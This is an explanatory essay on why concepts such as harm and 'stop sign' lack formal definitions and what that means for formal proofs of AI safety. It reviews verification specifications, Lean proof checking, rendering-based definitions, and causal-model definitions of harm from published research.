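# Why harm, danger and similar concepts lack formal definitions, and what this means for proofs about AI

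## What does a proof about an AI system need definitions for?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system has a particular property. Unlike testing, which runs a system on a limited number of inputs, a proof can cover every input. Engineers have long used formal verification on systems such as aircraft controllers, and some researchers want to extend it to AI so that a developer could prove that a model is safe. But a proof can contain only terms that have a formal definition, meaning one in a mathematical language that settles every case without further human judgement. Much of what people want from an AI system concerns harm, danger or manipulation, which have no accepted formal definitions.

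The formal statement of the property a system is meant to have is its specification. For neural networks, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the usual form:

> for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

Here f is the network, which turns one list of numbers into another. P and Q are predicates, functions that return true or false. P is true of the inputs that matter, and Q is true of acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier then looks for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false, or shows that none exists.

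The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, uses a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The network takes five measurements, including the distance to another aircraft and the angle between the two, and returns one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Property 3 of the benchmark requires that the network not return "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The engineers could easily define the everyday phrase "directly ahead" as a range of angles, because the network's inputs already include angles.

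### Writing "this model never outputs harmful instructions"

A language model is much larger than ACAS Xu, but most of the sentence "this model never outputs harmful instructions" is just as easy to express mathematically. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) formalize almost all of it in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary V. The model is a function M that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. To generate an answer, a computer draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it reaches an end marker or a maximum length L. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

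A first attempt at the specification is then: for every prompt x and every answer y that M can generate from x, Harmful(y) = no. This is too strict. The model attaches some probability to almost any token, so the chance of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero. A more realistic version sets a limit:

> for every prompt x, the probability that M generates an answer y with Harmful(y) = yes is at most ε,

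where ε is some small number, say one in a billion. Everything in this line has a definition except Harmful.

Nazeri and colleagues treat the harmful answers as a set and acknowledge that nobody can feasibly list them all. Instead of defining harm, they use an "oracle", a black box that returns 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. The oracle may be a list of banned tokens, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and their mathematics works the same way with each. A list of banned tokens settles every case, so it is a formal definition and could support a proof, but the proof would be about banned tokens rather than harm. Instructions for making a poison would count as harmless if they avoided the listed words, and a leaflet warning about the poison might count as harmful.

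Their one structural requirement is also questionable. Once the beginning of an answer counts as harmful, the whole answer must too, whatever follows. This makes sense for a robot that has already hit a wall, but less sense for text, because an answer might open with a fraudulent email and then explain how to recognise the fraud.

### What a proof checker confirms

Software can check proofs very reliably. The best-known example is Lean, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the official manual, The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

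Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the Lean version allows the solution 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

We would notice that mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. Other mistakes can go unnoticed because the faulty statement is still provable. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give a faulty version of the claim that every prime above 2 is odd: if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd. No prime equals 4, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean accepts a proof of it. Similarly, if Harmful is defined to be false for every text, we can prove of any model that it never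 outputs harmful text.

Experts can miss less obvious errors. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. Automated tests caught the omission, but they need examples of correct behaviour to start from, and Lahiri argues more generally that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

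### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, producing the proof took the most work. On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record.

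The steps of the argument are now beyond reasonable doubt. Whether the theorem is stated correctly still depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for groups that Lean's standard library does not yet contain. The Xena post calls the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right, and its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully. The proof is good evidence here because an error in defining one of the groups would probably make the theorem's list of groups wrong, and a false statement has no proof. This reasoning does not carry over to harm, because a definition of Harmful that misses half of all harmful texts makes a safety theorem easier to prove. Proving the theorem is therefore no evidence that the definition is sound.

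Formal statements often differ from what people meant. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did). *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) also found that many of the formal versions diverge from the written ones "in subtle or significant ways". Translation looks even harder outside pure mathematics. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work published since 2022, calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated English into a formal language for planning tasks, and between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The newest models may well do better, but someone still has to judge what the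 right meaning is.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer and the human check the question. Few people can follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but its statement is short, and comparing a short statement with its formal translation takes far less work than auditing the proof. Miranda sees no principled reason why even love could not be formalised, but this is a conjecture, and the essay does not attempt a definition. Fermat's Last Theorem is also a somewhat favourable example, because mathematicians had precise definitions of whole numbers and powers long before Lean, so the human only has to compare two versions of one sentence. For "harmful instructions", someone must first write the formal version.

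### Kinds of definition

There is more than one way to write a definition. An intensional definition gives the condition a thing must meet to fall under a concept. For example, a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. An extensional definition lists the things that fall under the concept, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 for the primes below ten. A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning that need not match its earlier use, and it can be intensional or extensional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), the logician Gottlob Frege held that mathematics should admit only stipulative definitions.

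Counterexamples also count against a definition that aims to describe an existing concept. The encyclopedia distinguishes three grades of success. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, and sense-adequate if it gives the word the right sense. ("Water is H₂O" has no possible counterexamples, but "water" and "H₂O" differ in sense.) A proof about every possible output doesn't need sense-adequacy, but it does need something close to intensional adequacy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, and people have written almost none of them. A definition of Harmful could therefore match human judgement on every existing text and still misclassify a new answer from a model.

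Every definition in a theorem is a stipulation. An author can define Harmful(y) as "y contains a banned token", and nobody can object on logical grounds. But a hospital or a regulator that relies on the theorem also needs this definition to be a good description of harm, and the proof doesn't establish that.

A definition can sometimes work as a compromise, keeping the central uses of a term and stipulating the rest. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this "explication". For example, set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This has odd, unintended consequences, but mathematicians accept them because they need only that two pairs are equal exactly when their first members are equal and their second members are equal. Anyone can verify that the definition meets this requirement, but there is no agreed test of this kind for a definition of harm.

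### The "guaranteed safe AI" framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what a proof of safety would require for AI systems in general. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which of those effects are acceptable;
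- a verifier, which supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

A proof about harm needs a world model because most harm happens after the output leaves the computer. Without one, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs. For example, it can show which advisory the ACAS Xu network gives, but not whether the aircraft collide.

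Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the problem of definition, using the example of a developer who wants a chatbot never to give "harmful" advice. They ask, "How should this specification be formalised?" Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the person and the circumstances, so a robust answer would need a very detailed world model. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. They add that harm is a vague predicate, with borderline cases in which people disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

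"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible specifications from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts. Hand-written specifications for limited properties are at Level 3, and Level 4 allows trained neural networks to supply the meaning of some human concepts. Some of the proposed applications look within reach, such as a computer that provably nobody can log into without the right credentials. The household robot seems harder, because part of its specification is the English phrase "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The paper responds to the general worry about formal specifications by pointing out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what the system should aim for. This is a fair point, but it doesn't remove the difficulty for proofs.

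### Three different complaints

The statement that harm "has no formal definition" can mean three things, and they call for different remedies.

The claim that harm lacks a formal definition can mean that nobody has written one. A suitable function might well exist mathematically, since there are finitely many texts of up to L tokens and each way of sorting them into harmful and harmless is a predicate. (This assumes that harm depends on the text alone, which the chatbot example makes doubtful.) But nobody has a formula that picks out the right predicate, and the remedy would be to write one.

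It can also mean that several definitions exist and none is generally accepted. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which leaves out any number that appeared twice. Both readings are easy to define exactly, and the user can say which one is right. Researchers have also published formal definitions of harm, but no single user's answer would settle the choice between them.

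A definition can also exist without anyone being able to compute what follows from it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that harm could be defined by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. Even if everyone accepted this definition, no computer could consult the group about every possible outcome.

Nazeri and colleagues note that, even with a simple oracle, nobody can in general calculate the exact probability of a harmful answer, because there are far too many possible answers to check. The probability can still be bounded. If 1,000 sampled answers to a prompt include no harmful one, a standard statistical formula puts the probability of harm for that prompt below about 0.5%, with 99% confidence. Nazeri and colleagues also search part of the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find, which gives a lower bound on the true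 probability. More computing time brings the two bounds closer together, but both concern harm as the oracle judges it, and more sampling cannot show whether the oracle is the right one.

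## Why is there no formal definition of a stop sign in an image?

There is no accepted formal definition of an image that shows a stop sign, even though hardly anyone disagrees about what stop signs look like and governments have defined them in great detail. So disagreement about what is harmful may not be the only reason that harm lacks a formal definition.

In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national manual on traffic control devices, reserves the octagon for stop signs and allows them no other shape. The usual minimum size is 30 by 30 inches on a single-lane road and 36 by 36 on a multi-lane one. The manual also bans any additional wording on the face of the sign. States publish drawings with further measurements. Maryland's *R1-1*, named after the sign's official code, specifies white letters 10 inches high for a 30-inch sign.

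Even "red" has a numerical definition. A Federal Highway Administration regulation (2024) lists four points on a standard colour chart, such as (0.648, 0.351), and the sign's colour must lie inside the four-sided region they form. The regulation also specifies the type of light and the angles for the measurement, and has a separate table for colours at night. With the right instruments, an inspector could check whether a piece of metal meets the standard.

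A self-driving car has only an image to go on. To a computer, a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers between 0 and 255. To prove that a car's network f always brakes for stop signs, we would need a specification such as:

> for every image x, if StopSign(x) then f(x) = "decelerate".

Everything here is easy to define except StopSign, a predicate that should be true of exactly the lists of numbers that show a stop sign.

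### From the sign to the pixels

FHWA's rules describe the sign alone, but the pixels in an image also depend on the camera, the light and everything else in the scene. From the side, the octagon looks narrower and its edges no longer have equal lengths. In a 1,000-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a 30-inch sign 100 metres away would be about 7 pixels across and its letters about 2 pixels high, which is too small to read. The federal colour test uses standard light, but the same red surface would produce very different pixel values at sunset or in the glare of headlights. Mud, snow or a branch can also hide part of the sign, and there is no obvious point at which people stop recognising it.

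In other cases, it is unclear what should count as a stop sign. A sign seen in a mirror has its letters backwards. A sign seen from behind is a blank octagon that gives drivers on that side no instruction to stop. A photograph of a good poster of a stop sign could match a photograph of a real one pixel for pixel, so if StopSign must be true of the real sign and false of the poster, no function of the pixels can define it.

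Defining a stop sign as a red octagon with the word "STOP" in white letters leaves "octagon" and "letter" to be defined in terms of pixels, and those definitions run into the same problems with distance, light and dirt. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls the difficulty with such definitions the "grounding problem". Its example is defining "Pedestrian" in terms of "Leg", "Torso", "Arm" and "Head", which are just as hard to specify.

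Programmers can write pixel-level definitions for objects in much simpler images. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, did this for coloured circles, squares and triangles on plain backgrounds, to score AI-generated pictures. Their program marks the pixels that fall within fixed limits for one of eight colours, joins neighbouring marked pixels into objects, and classifies each object by measurements such as the ratio of its width to its height. Even in these simple pictures, the program has to deal with ambiguous colours, irregular outlines, broken-up shapes and blurred edges. A stop sign photographed on a street doesn't have a plain background either.

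### Would a definition make machine learning unnecessary?

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry asked how one could specify a vehicle's module for distinguishing humans from other objects. They thought specifications for AI components were hard to write, "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test" (a test of whether a machine can pass for a human). They suggested specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, such as the distance it keeps from other objects.

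Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, cite this work for the difficulty of the problem and add that if engineers could capture all the essential features of stop signs at the level of pixels, "machine learning would not be necessary in the first place". A programmer could turn the definition directly into a detection program. Since engineers do train networks to detect stop signs, they presumably have no such definition.

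This argument describes current practice well, but it doesn't show that we lack a formal definition, because a trained network is itself an exact formula. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network consists of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations, and it gives an answer for every image. "The network g answers yes" is therefore a formal definition, which we got through machine learning.

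What we lack is a definition that people can check and that doesn't depend on training. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, built a tool that writes out a neural network as a logical formula. One line of the formula for a small example sets a weight equal to −5585077/33554432. The line is perfectly precise, but nobody could tell from thousands of lines like it whether the formula describes stop signs. Independence from training matters because, if StopSign(x) simply meant "g answers yes", g would be a perfect detector by definition, however often it missed real signs. (Xie and colleagues propose using a second, separately trained network in the specification.)

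The argument also assumes that anyone who has a definition can compute with it, which isn't true of a definition of harm that refers to a hypothetical group of wise humans. Similarly, a readable definition of a stop sign could exist, and we might still need a neural network to recognise stop signs in practice.

### Defining the concept by how images form

One way to get such a definition is to start with the scene instead of the pixels. Let S be a set of possible scenes, each described by a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours, together with the camera and the light. Let g be a renderer, a function that turns a scene into the image a camera would take. Then:

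> StopSign(x) is true if some scene s in S contains a stop sign and g(s) = x.

We can now use the rules for physical signs to determine which objects in the scene are stop signs. Viewpoint, light and dirt become variables in the description of the scene.

This definition covers too many images. If a stop sign were hidden behind a lorry, an image showing only the lorry would still count. We could require the sign to face the camera, be at least half visible, and be at least ten pixels across. These numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but people can read them and argue about them, unlike the weights of a network. A convincing poster would still count as a stop sign, because some other scene with a real sign would produce the same image.

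Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, handle such ambiguity differently. For each image, they take the set of correct answers for all the scenes that could have produced it, and measure a network's error against the answer in that set that makes the error largest. If an image could show either a real sign or a poster of one, the set contains both "yes" and "no", so either answer counts as an error.

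To use a rendering definition as a detector, a computer would have to search for a scene that produces the given image. Yang and Rinard know of no tractable way to decide whether an arbitrary image belongs to their set, even though their scenes vary in only two respects. A network would therefore still be useful even with such a definition. This shows that Xie and colleagues' argument doesn't extend to every exact definition, though it doesn't refute their argument about constraints directly on pixels.

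A proof can avoid the search by starting from the scenes:

> for every scene s in S, if s contains a visible stop sign, then f(g(s)) = "decelerate".

The verifier only has to run the renderer forwards, from scenes to images. Researchers have proved statements of this general form for much simpler scenes.

Yang and Rinard modelled a straight road under a black sky, with a camera that produces images of 32 by 32 grey pixels. The camera can move sideways and turn, and a network estimates its position and angle from the image. A few lines of geometry determine the brightness of every pixel. Yang and Rinard divided the possible camera positions and angles into 960,000 small cells. For each cell, they calculated the range of values that each pixel could take and used a solver to bound the network's answers over that range. In about 15 hours on 40 processors, they proved that the estimated position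 was never off by more than 12.66 units, or about 60 centimetres at a realistic scale. For 99% of the cells, the bound was 2.65 units or less.

*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) applies a similar approach to aircraft landing, using a geometric model of how a runway appears to a camera. The model is written as a neural network with weights chosen by hand, which is possible because a runway has a simple, known shape. Pedestrians have no such shape, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that any handmade model of their appearance would be laborious to build and still incomplete.

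### What a rendering definition takes on trust

A proof of this kind covers every scene in S, even when a continuous range of camera positions makes the number of scenes infinite. But the proof applies only to images produced by the renderer, not to those a car on the road receives from its camera.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues put a simulator, g, inside the theorem and accept that this defines a pedestrian "according to the inner workings of g". They note that the simulated images must look like real ones and cover a sufficient variety of situations, but the proof doesn't establish either. If the simulator never puts snow on a stop sign, for example, a network could ignore every snow-covered sign and still satisfy the theorem. Their experiment doesn't test these requirements, because its simulator is a short script that draws obstacles as single white pixels on a black background.

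The renderer is a stand-in, a formal object that a theorem uses in place of a missing definition. To draw a conclusion about real stop signs, we also need a bridge premise, an unproved claim that the stand-in agrees with the concept it replaces. Engineers can test this premise by comparing rendered images with photographs, but they can compare only a finite number of them.

More realistic renderers usually rely on machine learning, so the definition again depends on training. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, trained a network to draw a lane marker from the car's distance and angle to it. They then tried to prove that a second network could use the drawing to estimate the distance to within 0.25 metres. They describe the result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", where the decoder is the network that draws. The decoder's 16 by 16 pixel drawings scored 0.823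 on a standard measure of similarity to the original images, where 1 is a perfect match. Both networks learned from the same 10,000 simulated images. If those images left something out, the decoder would probably leave it out too, and the proof would not reveal the gap.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) works with scenes made of "Gaussian splats", soft coloured blobs that software can fit to photographs of a real place. The method calculates bounds on every image a camera could take from a continuous range of positions, in scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. These scenes are far more detailed than a bare road, but the bounds apply to the reconstruction, so an error in fitting the blobs would carry over into the proof.

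In earlier renderers, much of the variation came from random numbers with no physical meaning. In the most recent work, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a renderer whose inputs include physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. This makes it easier to see which conditions the proof is meant to cover. On a test of emergency braking with colour images, their method either proved safety or found a failure for over 80% of the possible starting states. They say that such a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. Because their renderer learned from simulated images, this depends on how closely the renderer matches the simulator and how closely the simulator matches real roads.

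A formal definition can be missing even when no values are in dispute. Values affect some choices, such as whether a car should brake for a convincing poster or how much of a sign must be visible, because these depend on how we weigh unnecessary stops against missed signs. But two engineers could agree on all of this, and give the same answer for every photograph, without being able to write StopSign(x) as a condition on pixels.

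FHWA has already defined the physical stop sign, so a rendering definition only has to connect the sign to the image. For harm, even a perfect model of how a chatbot's answer affects the world would not be enough, because someone would still have to define which effects are harms.

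## Can harm be defined formally?

Researchers have published several formal definitions of harm, most of them since 2022. Each determines whether an act was harmful, and often how harmful, but only after someone supplies a model of cause and effect, a measure of how well off people are, and a standard of comparison.

Most of these definitions build on the counterfactual comparative account, the philosophical view that an act harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. "Counterfactual" refers to what would have happened if something had been different. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls this account the most widely accepted definition of harm, but it has well-known problems.

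### Problems with the comparative account

In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Ben Bradley described two of these problems as very serious. One is pre-emption. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The comparative account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which seems wrong.

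The other problem is how to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. We can't solve this by ignoring all omissions, because people sometimes do harm by not acting, for example when they promise to water a neighbour's plants and don't.

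Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved concepts. Other philosophers defended the concept. Justin Klocksiem argued for the comparative account in the same year, and in 2016 Thomas Bontly proposed that an event harms a person if it, rather than some alternative, causes the person to be in one situation rather than a better one. Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg then published counterexamples to causal accounts of this kind. In one, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both eyes, but he could also have left Batman alone. If we compare his act only with the closest alternative, he seems to have benefited Batman.

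In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out that this literature relies on the word "cause" without defining it formally, even though computer scientists already had mathematical definitions of causation. Both their definition of harm and the one by Richens and colleagues use these tools.

### A definition with a default action

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable from its causes. Some variables are background factors, whose values come from outside the model and may be unknown. To work out what would have happened under a different action, we keep the background factors as they were, change the action, and recompute everything that depends on it.

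Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

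In their causal model, patients differ in three background factors, which are independent of each other:

- Half of patients are robust, meaning that they survive without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1. Patients who receive this treatment die only if they are resistant and not robust.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients who receive this treatment die only if they are allergic.

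The harm caused by an action is then:

> h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y*. Here a is the action that the agent took, x is the circumstances, and y is what happened. The symbol ā stands for the default action, with which we compare a. P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to outcome y*, given what we know about the actual case, and it comes from the causal model. U is a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off the person is. The "max" ensures that we count only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, so that benefits to some patients don't cancel out harm to others.

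In the example, let U be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not, and let the default be no treatment. The expected harm of a treatment is then the probability that a patient dies with it but would have lived without it. For treatment 1 this is 0, because everyone who dies is non-robust and would have died without treatment. For treatment 2 it is the probability that a patient is both robust and allergic, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

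Richens and colleagues define benefit in the same way, with the sign reversed. They prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so each improves on no treatment by 0.3. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either. To make the agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is a number that someone has to choose. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

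They also applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model of how symptoms respond to the dose, taken from an analysis of several randomised trials. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a zero dose as the default and λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, a dose with 2% less average effect caused 90% less expected harm. These figures depend on the model's assumption that a patient's random factors would have been the same at every dose.

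The default also helps with the golf clubs example. If the default is that Batman keeps the clubs, he does no harm by keeping them. If he were a shop assistant and Robin had already paid, the natural default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm Robin.

Pre-emption needs an extra step. Suppose Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. Richens and colleagues calculate the "direct" harm of the robbery by leaving out its effect on Eve, which makes Alice's act harmful. But they don't want to do this in every case. In one of their examples, Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The same equations describe both cases, but Alice seems to harm Bob only in the robbery. Richens and colleagues conclude that we are asking about direct harm in the robbery and total harm in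 the shooting, and they leave the choice between the two measures to the user.

### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Most machine learning systems pursue what Richens and colleagues call a factual objective: they maximise the expected value of a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Adding a risk penalty to the score can fail to make a system harm-averse, as one of their examples shows. Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty, because the penalty covers ordinary market fluctuations as well as those the assistant causes. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade once λ, the weight it gives to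 avoiding harm, exceeds about 12.

Their main theorem generalises this. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm. The theorem applies when an agent can choose between the default and at least two other actions, and none of these is better than another regardless of the outcome. For every factual objective, some change in how outcomes come about can then lead an agent following that objective to choose a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change.

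The proof constructs two environments in which each action has the same outcome probabilities in one as in the other. One action causes more harm than an equally good alternative in the first environment and less harm in the second. A factual objective depends only on the outcome probabilities, so it must rank the two actions the same way in both environments, and in one of them this leads to needless harm.

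The paper's abstract describes the result as being about any "factual definition of harm", but the theorem is about objectives. It assumes the paper's own definition of harm, so it can't show that this definition is better than its rivals. It also shows only that a bad environment exists, not that a real system is likely to encounter one. Even a harm-averse agent faces a difficulty, because the outcome statistics are the same in both of the proof's environments. The agent can't tell from them which environment it is in, so someone has to supply the causal model.

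### A definition with a default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The person's actual utility is below the default level, d.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

This definition of harm relies on Halpern's earlier definition of causation. To test whether an act caused an outcome, we replace the act with an alternative and see whether the outcome changes, but we may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. Batman was already dead, so the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

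The same reasoning applies to one of their military examples. A drone has to choose whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One houses refugees, and the other houses a rebel group that is about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. The rebels would have killed them otherwise, so under the simple comparative account the drone did not harm them. But if we hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill them, the refugees would have survived without the bomb, so the drone harmed them.

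In another example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. It will crash in 8 seconds unless it changes course, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the crash would have. Beckers and colleagues set Bob's utility at 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. If we hold fixed the fact that he did not hit the other car, he would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence. The car therefore harmed him if the default is 1.

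Many people would say that the car did Bob a favour. To account for this, Beckers and colleagues add a category of "strict harm", which applies only if the alternative would not actually have turned out worse. The manufacturer can then admit that the car harmed Bob but argue that the harm was justified because it was not strict. Bob replies that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If we add this option to the model and assume that he is right about his driving, the harm becomes strict. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but their definition shows that it is about whether the model should include this option and whether Bob could have avoided the obstacle.

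Richens and colleagues object that this definition implies harm where there is none. In their example, an officer decides not to try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had tried, and another kills him because the officer does not. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. So by this definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though the officer could not have saved him.

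Beckers and colleagues have their own objection to default actions. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug according to the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm, because the act and the default are the same. Richens and colleagues respond that an action can never be harmful compared with itself, and that in this case we should compare the drug with no treatment. This is reasonable, but it means we need to know what sort of verdict we want before we can pick the default.

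### How much harm?

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts of harm. If an act caused outcome o rather than o′, the harm is:

> max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where u is the utility function. If there are several alternatives, we take the largest result. For example, suppose that Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and she has only $5 in cash. Utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default is 0.2. If she leaves $1, the harm to the waiter is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because $5 was the most she could have left.

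This approach gives a harm of 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 2, compared with 0 and 0.1 under the other definition. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and Beckers and colleagues count all of these deaths as harm, including those of patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 fails to save 20%, and four fifths of these would have survived with treatment 2, so it harms 16%. Both definitions rank treatment 1 as less harmful, but only this one implies that it harms anyone. Richens and colleagues think that implication is odd, because no patient does worse with treatment 1 than with nothing. Doctors would normally say that the drug was less effective for some patients, not that it harmed them.

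Beckers and colleagues reply that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and someone who wanted to minimise harm would prefer this to treatment 2. Richens and colleagues don't simply minimise harm, so under their approach the choice depends on λ. No treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so if treatment 2 were the only one available, a doctor following their approach would withhold it whenever λ was above 3. In the aripiprazole experiment, they used λ values of 10 and 100.

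The choice of default can even reverse the ranking. Under the causal model and formula of Richens and colleagues, the expected harm of each option is:

| Option chosen | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

### What someone still has to supply

Both definitions are exact, but neither is a predicate like Harmful(y) until someone fills in three inputs.

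The causal model lists the available options, and people can disagree about which ones belong on the list. Beckers and colleagues describe a case where Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. If the only options in the model are this rescue and leaving Betty to drown, Veronica did no harm. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, she may have harmed Betty, depending on the default.

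The utility function is easy to write down when the only outcomes are life and death, which may be why so many of the examples involve them. In other cases it is less obvious what the utilities should be, or whose to use. In the example of a parent who refuses to buy a child ice cream, Beckers and colleagues suggest that we might use the parent's view of what is good for the child. Policies that affect many people require further choices, such as how much weight to give very small risks and whether to add a penalty when the harm falls on one group. *Quantifying Harm* has a parameter for each of these choices but no method for setting its value.

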